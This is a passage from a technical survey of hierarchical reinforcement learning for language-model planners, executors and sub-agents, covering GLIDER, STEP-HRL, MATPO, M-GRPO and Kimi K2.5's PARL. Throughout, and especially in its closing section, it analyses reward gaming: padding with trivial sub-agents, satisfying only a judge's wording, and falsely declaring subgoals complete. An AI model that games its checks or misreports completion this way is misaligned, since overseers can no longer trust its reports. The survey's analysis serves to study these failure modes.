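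Their remedy, STAC, changes only the advantage for KEEP or SWITCH. After HiPER has rescaled those advantages to a standard deviation of 1, STAC subtracts 0.1 from the advantage of a SWITCH if the old subgoal has lasted only one turn, and from that of a KEEP if the subgoal has lasted eight or more. HiPER's own penalty goes into the reward, so, unlike STAC's, it also shifts the critic's targets and the advantages of other decisions.

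Early switching fell to 7% of turns on ALFWorld, and the average segment lengthened to four turns. The success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop. The gains were larger with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld and from 1.8% to 17.6% on WebShop. Each result averages only three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8.1-point gain on ALFWorld runs from 0.2 to 16 points. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues turned HiPER's penalty off for these comparisons, so a well-tuned penalty might have done as well.

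Longer subgoals weren't always better, because some subgoals take only one turn. Raising STAC's penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced early switching on ALFWorld further, to 2%, but it also lowered the success rate to 87.5%.

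## Rewarding the executor for completing subtasks

HiPER and HiMAC train the executor on the result of the whole task. Other systems follow Dayan and Hinton's feudal rule of rewarding obedience. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to language-model agents in a system called GLIDER. The planner receives the environment's reward, summed over each segment. The executor receives a reward of 1 when a completion judge (whatever decides that a subtask is finished) accepts its work, and 0 otherwise.

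### Two rewards for one run

Each segment of a run produces one training record for the planner and one for each of the executor's turns:

$$\text{planner:}\quad (d;\; o_t,\; g_t,\; R_t,\; o_{t+c}), \qquad R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} r_i$$

$$\text{executor:}\quad (g_t;\; o_i,\; a_i,\; \hat r_i,\; o_{i+1}), \qquad i=t,\dots,t+c-1$$

Here $d$ is the task description, $o$ the environment's latest text, $g$ the subtask, $a$ a command and $r$ the environment's reward. The segment lasts $c$ turns, and $c$ can vary between subtasks. The completion reward $\hat r$ is 1 on the turn that completes the subtask and 0 on all others. As in Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, the executor isn't told what the subtask is for, because its record leaves out the task description.

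One published run shows how far the two rewards can diverge. The agent has to boil apple juice in ScienceWorld, which gives points for partial progress. The agent uses the command "focus on" to indicate which substance it has chosen.

| Subtask | Commands | Planner's reward | Executor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to kitchen | open door; go to kitchen | 0.03 | 1 |
| Prepare tools for measuring temperature and boiling | pick up thermometer; pick up metal pot | 0 | 1 |
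| Find apple juice and focus on it | open cupboard; focus on apple juice (rejected) | 0 | 0 |
| Find apple juice and focus on it | open fridge; focus on apple juice | 0.67 | 1 |
| Heat apple juice with stove | move cup to stove; activate stove | 0.02 | 0 |

The stove was broken and the run failed, but the executor still had three successes to learn from. The planner earned no reward when the executor collected the tools, so it has to rely on its critic's estimates of later rewards to learn that this subtask is useful.

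The last row shows a weakness of the completion reward, which is 0 whether the executor performs poorly or the subtask is impossible. The executor gave sensible commands but got 0 because the stove didn't work. The planner, which was only partly trained, then wrote "Can't heat apple juice because stove is broken" as the next subtask. No command could complete that, so the executor got another 0.

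This reward also ignores the state the executor leaves things in. HiPER credits the last action of a segment with the planner's estimate of what comes next, so an executor that washes a cup and then leaves it behind would get less credit. GLIDER's executor gets a reward of 1 either way, and its records end with the segment. The executor also has little incentive to finish quickly. With GLIDER's discount of 0.99, finishing on the tenth turn instead of the first lowers its return only from 1 to 0.91.

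### Learning from divided demonstrations

GLIDER starts from expert runs that come with the benchmarks. These contain commands but no subtasks, so GPT-4 divides each run into subtasks and names them. In one example, the agent finds a turtle egg outdoors and puts it in a red box in the kitchen. GPT-4 divides the eight commands into finding the egg, taking it to the kitchen and moving it to the box.

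The model first learns to imitate GPT-4's subtasks when prompted as the planner and the expert's commands when prompted as the executor. Both roles share the same weights. Training updates only a small set of added weights (known as LoRA) and keeps the rest frozen.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset, with an IQL-style critic and advantage-weighted imitation, much like offline ArCHer. The critic is a few extra layers on the same model. Both levels share it, so it must predict future game points for the planner and subtask completion for the executor.

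Hu and colleagues combined one part expert runs with two parts weaker runs, which they collected from partly trained models. With this mix, Llama 3 8B scored 68.3 out of 100 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. It scored 29.7 with only expert runs in the reinforcement learning stage, and 36.0 with only weaker runs. The researchers suggest that expert runs cover too few situations. The completion reward may add to the problem, because nearly every expert segment ends with a reward of 1, so the critic trains on hardly any failures to contrast with the successes.

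They also removed the hierarchy and each training stage in turn. The scores are again for unseen ScienceWorld tasks:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, imitation then offline RL | 48.5 | 56.9 | 53.9 |
| Two levels, imitation only | 44.5 | 48.1 | 50.2 |
| Two levels, offline RL only | 50.4 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| Two levels, imitation then offline RL | 53.6 | 61.3 | 68.3 |

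Offline reinforcement learning added 9 to 18 points over imitation alone. The second level added about 5 points for the two smaller models and 14 for the largest. The 14-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the flat 8B model scored lower than the flat 3B model, which is from a newer generation of Llama.

A reusable executor should also help with new tasks. To test this, Hu and colleagues left three ScienceWorld tasks out of training, then trained GLIDER online on each one. Only the planner was meant to learn from the new task, but the two roles share weights, so the executor couldn't be frozen. Hu and colleagues instead kept training it on the old demonstrations to preserve its skills. GLIDER started with higher scores than two standard actor-critic methods and improved faster.

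### A running summary of the current subtask

An agent that has opened five drawers needs to remember which ones were empty, but the full history of a run gets longer with every turn. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that history with a short summary of the current subtask. The system, STEP-HRL, uses the same two rewards as GLIDER.

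The summary $p$ is empty when a subtask begins. After each command, the model rewrites it from the subtask, the last command, the environment's reply and the previous summary:

$$p_i \sim \pi^{p}(\cdot \mid g,\; a_{i-1},\; o_i,\; p_{i-1})$$

The executor chooses its next command from the subtask, the latest observation and this summary. When the subtask ends, the planner receives the final summary $\hat p$, along with the task description, the list of earlier subtasks and the current observation. The summaries therefore become part of both training records. For subtask $k$, with $o^k_0$ as its first observation, these are

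$$\text{planner:}\quad (\hat p_{k-1},\; o^k_0,\; g_k,\; R_k,\; \hat p_k,\; o^{k+1}_0)$$

$$\text{executor:}\quad (o_i,\; p_i,\; a_i,\; \hat r_i,\; o_{i+1},\; p_{i+1})$$

In a published run where the agent has to boil water, the stove is again broken. The summary includes this, and the planner sends the executor to heat the water in the foundry instead. When the executor turns on the tap in the same run, the game replies only that the sink is active, but the summary states that the pot is now full. That is a fair guess, but such guesses are risky because the executor can't look back at the history to correct a wrong one.

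The expert runs need more preparation than GLIDER's. A DeepSeek model and hand-written rules add both subtasks and summaries to them. In ALFWorld, for example, the summary of a search has to list every place the agent looked without finding the object. The planner, the executor and the summary writer share one set of weights, but each has its own critic. The paper defines no separate reward for summaries, so it is unclear what the summary writer's critic learns to predict.

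After training the model by imitation, Zhen and colleagues use it to collect further runs, about a quarter of which fail. They sample subtasks and summaries but always take the executor's most likely command, to avoid malformed commands. This limits what the executor can learn from the completion reward, because the data rarely include two different commands in the same situation.

The results on unseen tasks are mostly well above GLIDER's:

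| Model | ScienceWorld, GLIDER | ScienceWorld, STEP-HRL | ALFWorld, GLIDER (%) | ALFWorld, STEP-HRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.14 | 75.21 | 74.83 | 97.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.34 | 77.81 | 75.38 | 97.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.29 | 61.79 | – | 94.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.62 | 49.78 | – | 89.60 |

With the two larger models, STEP-HRL leads by about 10 points on ScienceWorld and 22 on ALFWorld. With the 3B model the lead on ScienceWorld disappears, and with the 1B model GLIDER is ahead. Zhen and colleagues probably didn't retrain GLIDER with their own subtasks, because their figures for it match the published ones exactly. Some of the difference could therefore come from better annotations.

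On ALFWorld, the Llama 3 8B agent failed only three of 134 tasks, and all three required placing two objects. It did less well on ScienceWorld, where it apparently never finished three types of task, including growing fruit and measuring a melting point, but still had average scores between 21 and 43 on them. The planner's reward includes these partial points, so a planner can earn a fairly high reward on tasks that it never completes.

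Zhen and colleagues tested three reduced versions of their system on unseen ScienceWorld tasks: one without summaries, one without the hierarchy and one without offline reinforcement learning. All three did worse than the full system. The researchers single out the summary as the central component. Without it, many different situations look the same to the executor.

The STEP-HRL paper also reports that imitation alone beat the earlier systems. If those systems include GLIDER, which scored 65.14 with Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning added at most about 10 points to STEP-HRL's final 75.21, and the completion reward contributed only part of that. Most of STEP-HRL's performance would then come from copying well-annotated expert runs, though its shorter inputs may also help.

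### A completion check written as code

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses a language model only once, before training begins. Its environment is TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting, where the agent gets a list of recipes and has to gather materials and make a particular item. The language model reads 50 demonstrations and writes two Python functions. One cuts a run into segments with subgoals, and the other checks whether the agent's inventory satisfies a given subgoal. Small networks then learn to plan and execute without the language model.

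The planner and the executor both start with imitation and then practise in a learned model of the game. The executor trains first. If it reaches the subgoal within a step limit, it learns to repeat the actions it took, while failed attempts get zero weight. Each action in a successful attempt of $n$ actions gets a weight of $1/n$, so actions from quicker solutions have more influence. For example, an action counts 0.25 in a four-step success and 0.1 in a ten-step one.

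The planner then learns using the trained executor. It gets no credit for individual subgoals, but if the run produces the final item, each of its $l$ subgoals gets a weight of $1/l$. Training in this order means the planner doesn't have to adapt to a changing executor, as it would in GLIDER.

When the executor fails a subgoal in the planner's practice environment, the simulation returns to the state before the attempt. In the real game, the executor may have used up materials during the failed attempt, so this flaw could lead the planner to underestimate the risk of ambitious subgoals.

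SCOPE made the required item in 56% of games, compared with 52% for ADaPT, a hierarchical agent that prompts GPT-3.5 throughout the game. SCOPE took 3 seconds per game, and ADaPT took 164. The difference in success rate is small, and unlike ADaPT, SCOPE was trained on demonstrations. The speedup is more convincing, although it mostly comes from using small local networks instead of a large remote model.

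### What each kind of judge gets wrong

SCOPE's judge works because TextCraft's state is a list of items and quantities. Hu and colleagues say that subtask completion in GLIDER is also easy to read from the environment's text, and give the example of reaching the kitchen. But the subtask "Prepare tools for measuring temperature and boiling" doesn't specify which tools are enough.

GLIDER's prompts also ask both the executor and the planner to judge whether a subtask is complete. The executor has to state this with each command. The planner gets a separate prompt with the subtask, the commands and the observations before and after, and answers true or false. Presumably the executor's statement ends the segment and the planner's answer sets the reward, but the paper doesn't make this explicit.

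STEP-HRL judges subtask completion differently at different training stages. In the expert runs, DeepSeek and the rules determine where subtasks end. In the runs that the model collects, and after training, the executor determines this. HiMAC's executor also signals when it has finished a subtask, but it receives no reward for the signal.

| Completion judge | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
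| Check in the environment | SCOPE's inventory function | The condition doesn't quite match the subtask |
| Label from a language model | GLIDER's true-or-false prompt | It accepts commands that look right but failed |
| Trained detector | An option in SCOPE, for the final goal only | It misjudges states unlike its training data |
| Executor's own statement | STEP-HRL's completion flag | It stops too early or too late |

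An environment check can test for the wrong condition even though it always reads the state correctly. If the subtask is "clean the cup" and the check looks for any clean cup, an executor in a kitchen that already has one passes immediately, without cleaning anything.

A language model can judge subtasks that no simple check covers, but it must rely on the text alone. GLIDER also uses the same model as judge and executor, with different prompts, so a mistake about which command fills a pot, for example, may affect both roles.

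Good examples of failure are hard to find when training a detector. For environments where code can't check the final goal, Lu and colleagues suggest training one on their demonstrations. But all those demonstrations succeed, so the only negative examples would be earlier moments in successful runs. The training data would include no near misses, such as an agent that has made the wrong colour of glass.

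In STEP-HRL, the executor writes the completion flag together with the command, before the environment replies, so the flag is a prediction. If the executor in the apple juice run had written "focus on apple juice" and declared the subtask complete, it would have been wrong, because the game rejected the command. GLIDER could catch this error because its true-or-false prompt includes the final observation.

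Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that early and late flags can distort the critic's estimates and cause the two levels to get out of sync. An early flag is probably worse than a late one, which mainly wastes turns. The early flag adds an unfinished subtask to the planner's list of earlier subtasks, and the planner may not detect the mistake unless the summary or the next observation reveals it.

Neither GLIDER's paper nor STEP-HRL's reports how often its judge is right. A single accuracy figure would not be enough anyway, because the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Suppose the executor truly completes a subtask with probability $p$, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of failures and wrongly rejects a fraction $m$ of successes. The average completion reward is then

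$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = f + p\,(1-m-f)$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, a method that works 80% of the time earns 0.76 on average, and one that works 40% of the time earns 0.48. The better method earns more even though the judge makes many mistakes, so training should still favour it, but more slowly. This holds only if $f$ and $m$ are the same for both methods. For example, if the judge accepts every attempt that ends at the sink, an executor that walks there and does nothing else always earns 1.

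### Which level should learn from rewards?

GLIDER and STEP-HRL train both the planner and the executor on rewards. In *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026), the planner gets no reward and only learns to imitate the subgoals in the demonstrations. The executor learns from a reward attached to each command, first offline and then by acting in the environment, with a penalty for drifting too far from its offline version. This reverses GLIDER's online stage, where the planner adapts and the executor is supposed to stay fixed.

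The two levels use the same frozen model but have separate sets of trainable weights, so training the executor doesn't change the planner. On familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, separate weights gave clearly higher scores than shared ones.

Park and Kwon also tried all four combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning for the planner and executor, again on ScienceWorld with Llama 3.1 8B. Training the planner with reinforcement learning and the executor by imitation worked worst. Reinforcement learning for both gave unstable results, and imitation for both reached a competitive median but failed often. They conclude that the planner needs to learn from demonstrations, which provide a steady signal, and the executor from practice. This evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, and HiPER's planner learned well from rewards on ALFWorld, so the conclusion may not hold for other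 training methods.

They retrained GLIDER for comparison. With Mistral 7B, the results were:

| Benchmark | GLIDER, retrained (%) | Multi² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| ALFWorld, new kinds of task | 45.7 | 50.7 |
| TextCraft | 28.5 | 44.5 |

Multi² outscores GLIDER throughout, but on new kinds of task both systems score far below the results Hu and colleagues published for GLIDER on unseen tasks with an earlier version of Mistral 7B. Park and Kwon built their own subtask data and split the tasks differently, with new goal templates in the harder set. Those choices changed GLIDER's scores by more than the gap between the two systems, so Multi²'s scores can't be compared with STEP-HRL's.

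A planner that only imitates demonstrations also can't learn from experience which subgoals fail. This should matter most on new kinds of task, where the demonstrations offer the least guidance. Results on such tasks are mixed. On ScienceWorld, Multi² beat GLIDER by 11 points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but with Llama 3.1 8B it scored 30.7 to GLIDER's 34.4.

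## Training a planner that delegates to separate sub-agents

In GLIDER, the planner and the executor take turns in a single run, and the planner reads the environment's text when each subtask ends. Systems for long web searches often separate the two levels further. The planner writes a task, a sub-agent carries it out in its own context (the text a model can read when it writes), and the planner gets back only a short report.

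*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the Chinese language-model developer Moonshot AI, describes a large example. A user gave the K2.5 model 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The model created one sub-agent for each video. Each sub-agent extracted frames, wrote an analysis file and sent back a summary. The planner, which the Kimi Team calls an orchestrator, read the files and built the page.

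The planner needs only two extra tools to delegate. One creates a sub-agent from a name and instructions, and the other sends it a task. The sub-agent has its own search and browser tools and returns a single message when it finishes.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, give two reasons for separating the planner's context from those of its sub-agents. Web pages quickly fill the limited amount of text that a model can read, and noisy pages can disrupt its planning. If eight sub-agents each read ten pages of 3,000 tokens and write a 100-token report, the planner reads 800 tokens instead of 240,000. Reading all 240,000 would nearly fill K2.5's context of 256,000 tokens.

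The drawback of delegating is that the planner can't check work it doesn't see. A wrong date from an unreliable page looks the same in a sub-agent's report as a correct one. If the planner describes the task vaguely, the sub-agent may also return an accurate but useless report.

### One result with many possible causes

Suppose a user asks for the opening years of eight museums, and the outcome reward is 1 only if all eight are right. The planner sends one sub-agent to research each museum, and each sub-agent is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the run succeeds 43% of the time. In a failed run, an average of 6.6 of the eight sub-agents were right, but every agent receives a reward of 0.

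The outcome still carries some information about each sub-agent. A wrong report lowers the chance of success from 43% to zero, while a correct one raises it to 48%. With one museum and one sub-agent, a correct report would raise it from 90% to 100%. The reward for good work therefore gets harder to detect as the planner delegates to more sub-agents.

Mo and colleagues show that sharing one reward is nevertheless correct on average. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of everything the planner and the sub-agents wrote, multiplied by the probabilities of the tools' responses. The tools don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient:

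$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(\tau)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j^{t}\mid h_j^{t})\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole run, and $r(\tau)$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The planner writes turn $a_t$ in context $h_t$. The sub-agent working on task $t$ writes turns $a_j^t$ in its own contexts $h_j^t$. The planner's last turn is the answer, so there are $T-1$ tasks.

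Their method, MATPO, applies GRPO to this gradient, so everything that the planner and the sub-agents write in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r(\tau_i)-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

One model plays both roles under different prompts. This saves memory, and existing training software can handle it with few changes.

AgentFlow uses the same formula but trains only the planner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built it from four modules, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On each turn, the planner sets a subgoal and picks a tool, the executor runs the tool, and a verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, a generator writes the answer, and a language model judges whether that answer is right. AgentFlow's executor makes only one tool call at a time,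 so it is a much simpler sub-agent than the ones that research a museum.

The planner reads a structured memory of earlier turns instead of a growing transcript. This lets the training algorithm, Flow-GRPO, treat each turn as a separate one-turn task whose reward is the final outcome of the whole run. But as with ordinary GRPO, a pointless search in a successful run gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. Li and colleagues accept this because they consider hand-made rewards for intermediate steps brittle.

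Li and colleagues stress that the planner should train inside the running system, where it encounters the tool errors and misleading results that its own choices produce. They report that Flow-GRPO did far better than training the planner to imitate recorded examples.

### Rewarding sub-agents for their own work

A separate reward for each sub-agent could reduce the noise. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, introduce M-GRPO, which trains a planner and a sub-agent with separate weights. Both start from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Their rewards are

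$$R_{\text{planner}} = 0.1\,f + 0.9\,c, \qquad R_{\text{sub}} = 0.1\,f + 0.4\,c + 0.5\,e$$

where $f$ is 1 for output in a valid format, $c$ measures whether the planner's final answer is correct, and $e$ is a language model's rating of the sub-agent's own work. Output in an invalid format gets a total reward of 0, whatever its content.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that $e$ is 1 for good work and 0 for poor work, that all output has a valid format, and that the four cases below are equally common:

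| Sub-agent's work | Final answer | M-GRPO reward | M-GRPO advantage | MATPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 1.0 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.6 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Poor | Right | 0.5 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Poor | Wrong | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1 |

MATPO discourages good work in a failed run and encourages poor work in a successful one. M-GRPO gets both cases right, but only by a small margin and only if the rating is accurate. The rating has the same weaknesses as GLIDER's completion judge.

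Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. They argue that more weight on the final answer would make the training signal noisy, and that more weight on the rating would teach sub-agents to earn high ratings for work that doesn't help. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper's ablations don't vary the weights.

The rating measures how well a sub-agent did its task, not how much the task contributed to the answer. For example, a sub-agent could do excellent research on a ninth museum that the user didn't ask about. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases credit on the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that measures contribution directly. A participant's Shapley value is the change in the result when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. An exact calculation for eight sub-agents would need the result for each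 of 256 combinations of reports, so larger groups need an approximation.

### When the number of sub-agents varies

GRPO was designed for attempts that are each a single sequence of text. According to *Mosaic* (October 2026), most variants of GRPO still assume this, although many agents now work across several sessions. An attempt at the museum question might contain two sub-agent runs or ten, depending on how the planner divides the work.

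M-GRPO forces every attempt to contribute the same number of sub-agent runs, $d$. Hong and colleagues recommend a value that about 99% of attempts don't exceed, and they use 8. If an attempt has fewer runs, the method duplicates some at random. If it has more, the method drops some at random. With $K$ attempts at a question, the advantages are

$$\hat A_k^{\text{planner}} = \frac{R_k^{\text{planner}}-\mu_{\text{planner}}}{\sigma_{\text{planner}}}, \qquad \hat A_{k,i}^{\text{sub}} = \frac{R_{k,i}^{\text{sub}}-\mu_{\text{sub}}}{\sigma_{\text{sub}}}$$

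The planner's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the $K$ attempts at a question, while the sub-agent's come from all $d \times K$ runs. Hong and colleagues use $K = 8$ and $d = 8$, so the sub-agent's baseline uses 64 runs.

This procedure gives each attempt the same weight, so a sub-agent run counts for more when its attempt has fewer runs. If one attempt has two sub-agent runs and another has eight, each run in the first counts four times as much, on average, as each run in the second. The procedure has nothing to duplicate when an attempt has no sub-agent runs.

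The shared baseline causes another problem, because the 64 runs may involve very different tasks. One sub-agent might have to find a museum's website, and another might have to find a date that the website omits. The first will usually get a higher rating, so it gets a positive advantage for having an easy task. GRPO's comparisons work best when all attempts start from the same point, but here only the planner's attempts do.

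Hong and colleagues found that this alignment raised the training reward compared with an earlier version of their system. The earlier version also learned from older data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplicating and dropping runs.

MATPO lets the number of sub-agent runs vary. It divides the loss for each attempt by the total length of the text written by the planner and its sub-agents. If the planner writes 1,000 tokens and eight sub-agents write 2,000 each, the planner's text is about 6% of the total. The planner's own decisions therefore count less in the update when it delegates more. AgentFlow and Kimi K2.5 avoid this problem by training only on the planner's text.

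### Rewarding a planner for delegating

Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, making it far larger than the other models in these experiments. The Kimi Team trains the planner and keeps the sub-agents frozen at an earlier stage of the model's training. The planner treats their reports like any other response from the environment. The team chose this design because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did.

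The method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), adds two bonuses to the outcome reward:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. The planner earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for creating sub-agents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the share of assigned subtasks that they complete. The Kimi Team describes both bonuses only in words and doesn't publish values for the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

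The first bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the planner stops delegating and does everything itself. The second is meant to prevent spurious parallelism, in which the planner creates many sub-agents to collect the first bonus without dividing the work usefully.

The following invented numbers show how these failures could arise. Early in training, the planner succeeds 50% of the time alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it still writes poor tasks. Both weights are 0.2, any delegation earns the full parallel bonus, and sub-agents finish 90% of useful subtasks.

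| Planner's strategy | Outcome only | With parallel bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegate useful subtasks | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Assign impossible subtasks, then work alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Assign trivial subtasks, then work alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With only the outcome reward, the planner scores highest by working alone, so it gets too little practice to learn to delegate well. With the parallel bonus, useful delegation scores higher than working alone, but pointless delegation scores even higher. The finish bonus then makes useful subtasks score higher than impossible ones. It can't rule out trivial subtasks, because it measures whether sub-agents finish, not whether their work matters.

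The Kimi Team therefore reduces both weights to zero during training. This returns the example to its first column, where padding the run with trivial subtasks earns nothing extra. By then, useful delegation must succeed more than 50% of the time, or the planner will go back to working alone. Serial collapse can return if the bonuses disappear too early, and the planner may spend much of its training on padding if they last too long. The team doesn't publish the schedule or report any experiments that remove one bonus at a time.

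The advantage is simpler than in the other three methods. For attempt $j$ at task $x$, it is

$$\hat A_j = r(x,y_j) - \bar r(x)$$

where $y_j$ is the model's output and $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward across the attempts. There is no division by the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds with a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.875, compared with about 2.6 under GRPO. The update also ignores any token whose probability has moved too far from its old value in either direction, whereas PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. The Kimi Team found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

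None of the four methods trains a critic, which Yang and colleagues found to be typical of reinforcement learning for language models.

### Counting only the longest branch

PARL also encourages delegation through the way it counts steps. An ordinary limit on the total number of steps would give the planner no reason to run sub-agents in parallel. The Kimi Team instead counts critical steps, which measure how long the run would take if parallel work really happened at the same time:

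$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

In stage $t$, the planner takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$. Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts.

Suppose each of eight museums takes 20 steps to research. A planner working alone needs 160 steps. With eight sub-agents, it needs one step to delegate, 20 for the parallel research and one to answer, for a total of 22. If the planner instead gives five museums to one sub-agent and one each to three others, the total is 102. The measure therefore favours an even division of the work.

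Useless sub-agents don't change this measure as long as they finish before the slowest useful one, so it doesn't train the planner either to create them or to avoid them. Adding eight that take five steps each would leave the total at 22, even though they use 40 steps of computation.

The training tasks also favor delegation. Many require searching a large number of independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within the step limit. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. Kimi's product announcement is more direct about the purpose, describing a bottleneck that makes working in sequence impractical. The Kimi Team writes that the planner learns from feedback whether to delegate, but the tasks and limits make delegation much more likely. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

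### Reported gains over a single agent

The four papers measure their gains in different ways:

| System | Parts trained | Benchmarks | Comparison | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | Planner | Ten benchmarks in four areas | Best competing systems | Search 14.9%, agentic tasks 14.0%, maths 14.5%, science 4.1% |
| MATPO | Both roles, shared weights | GAIA-text, WebWalkerQA, FRAMES | Single-agent baselines | 18.38% on average, relative |
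| M-GRPO | Both roles, separate weights | GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch, WebWalkerQA | Single agent trained with GRPO | Higher training reward, shown as curves |
| Kimi K2.5 | Planner | BrowseComp, WideSearch, in-house tasks | K2.5 as a single agent | 17.8, 6.3 and 16.7 points |

Most of these benchmarks contain questions that require searching the web and combining several sources. WideSearch requires collecting large sets of facts and scores the individual items.

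AgentFlow was compared with other systems, including single models trained to use tools and multi-module systems without training, rather than with a single-agent version of itself. Its average gains therefore mix the effects of the design and the training. MATPO's comparison is more direct, but its gain is relative, so an improvement from 30% to 35.5%, for example, would count as a gain of about 18%.

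In M-GRPO's experiments, the single agent had the same tools as the sub-agent and the same starting model. However, its training used 32 GPUs, while the two-model system's used 64. Some of the difference in results could come from the extra computation or from having a second set of weights to train.

K2.5's largest gain depends heavily on the baseline. On BrowseComp, the planner with sub-agents scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%, but any single-agent run that outgrew the model's context counted as a failure. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. The team ran this benchmark only once per setting. The sub-agents also had a generous limit of 100 steps each, while the planner had 15.

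The time savings are larger. On WideSearch, the Kimi Team reports that the system with sub-agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. These figures measure waiting time, and total computation could be higher with sub-agents. The team doesn't report how well K2.5 uses sub-agents before PARL, so it is unclear how much of either gain comes from training the planner.

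### Should the sub-agents stay frozen?

Freezing the sub-agents removes much of the non-stationarity in two-level training. The same task always has the same chance of producing a good report, so the planner can learn which tasks its sub-agents handle well. To save computation, the Kimi Team starts with small sub-agents and later replaces them with larger ones, which brings back some of the non-stationarity. A planner that has learned to write very simple tasks for a weak sub-agent may then need to learn to delegate more.

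However, a frozen sub-agent can't improve. If it always relies on the first search result, the planner can only work around this, for example by requiring two sources. Hong and colleagues compared training only the planner with training both the planner and the sub-agent, starting from the same checkpoint. Training both gave better results on all three benchmarks throughout the second stage of training. Training only the planner still gave a higher reward than training a single agent.

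This doesn't show that the Kimi Team made the wrong choice. M-GRPO rates sub-agents on their own work, which reduces the uncertainty about credit that led the Kimi Team to freeze K2.5's sub-agents. M-GRPO also has one kind of sub-agent with a fixed set of tools, whereas K2.5's planner writes new instructions for each sub-agent. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as planners of this kind, defines an agent swarm as a system that creates sub-agents during the run with different roles, tools and even underlying models. Comparing rewards within a group of such varied sub-agents would be harder than in M-GRPO. The Kimi Team reports no experiment in which it trained both levels.

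*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes the separation further in a medical system. It trains a supervisor over frozen sub-agents and gives the supervisor ground-truth observations during training, so a sub-agent's mistake can't make a good decision by the supervisor look bad. But the supervisor gets no practice handling the wrong reports it will receive once the real sub-agents supply the evidence.

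## How planners and executors can exploit subgoal rewards

Kimi K2.5's bonuses for delegation could reward padding, and a similar risk arises whenever an agent earns reward for something other than the result of the whole task. Subgoal gaming, or earning subgoal rewards without advancing the task, requires no intention to cheat, since training makes whatever earns reward more likely. The form it takes depends on which level earns the reward, and for what:

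| Level | Source of reward | Ways to earn it without helping the task |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Each completed subgoal | Set trivial subgoals, or far too many |
| Executor | Each subgoal the judge accepts | Satisfy only the judge's wording, declare success early, or leave the world in a state that harms the next subgoal |
| Both | The outcome alone | None of these, though the agent may still fool the check on the outcome |

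The planners in GLIDER and STEP-HRL get no reward for subgoal completion, so setting an easy subgoal doesn't increase their reward unless it leads to points in the game.

In HiMAC, both levels learn from the return of the whole run, which removes most of these incentives. One remains because Jin and colleagues stop and penalise a run if the executor doesn't mark its subgoal as complete within a step limit. A stuck executor can avoid this penalty by falsely marking the subgoal as complete, and it loses no reward by doing so if the run would have failed anyway.

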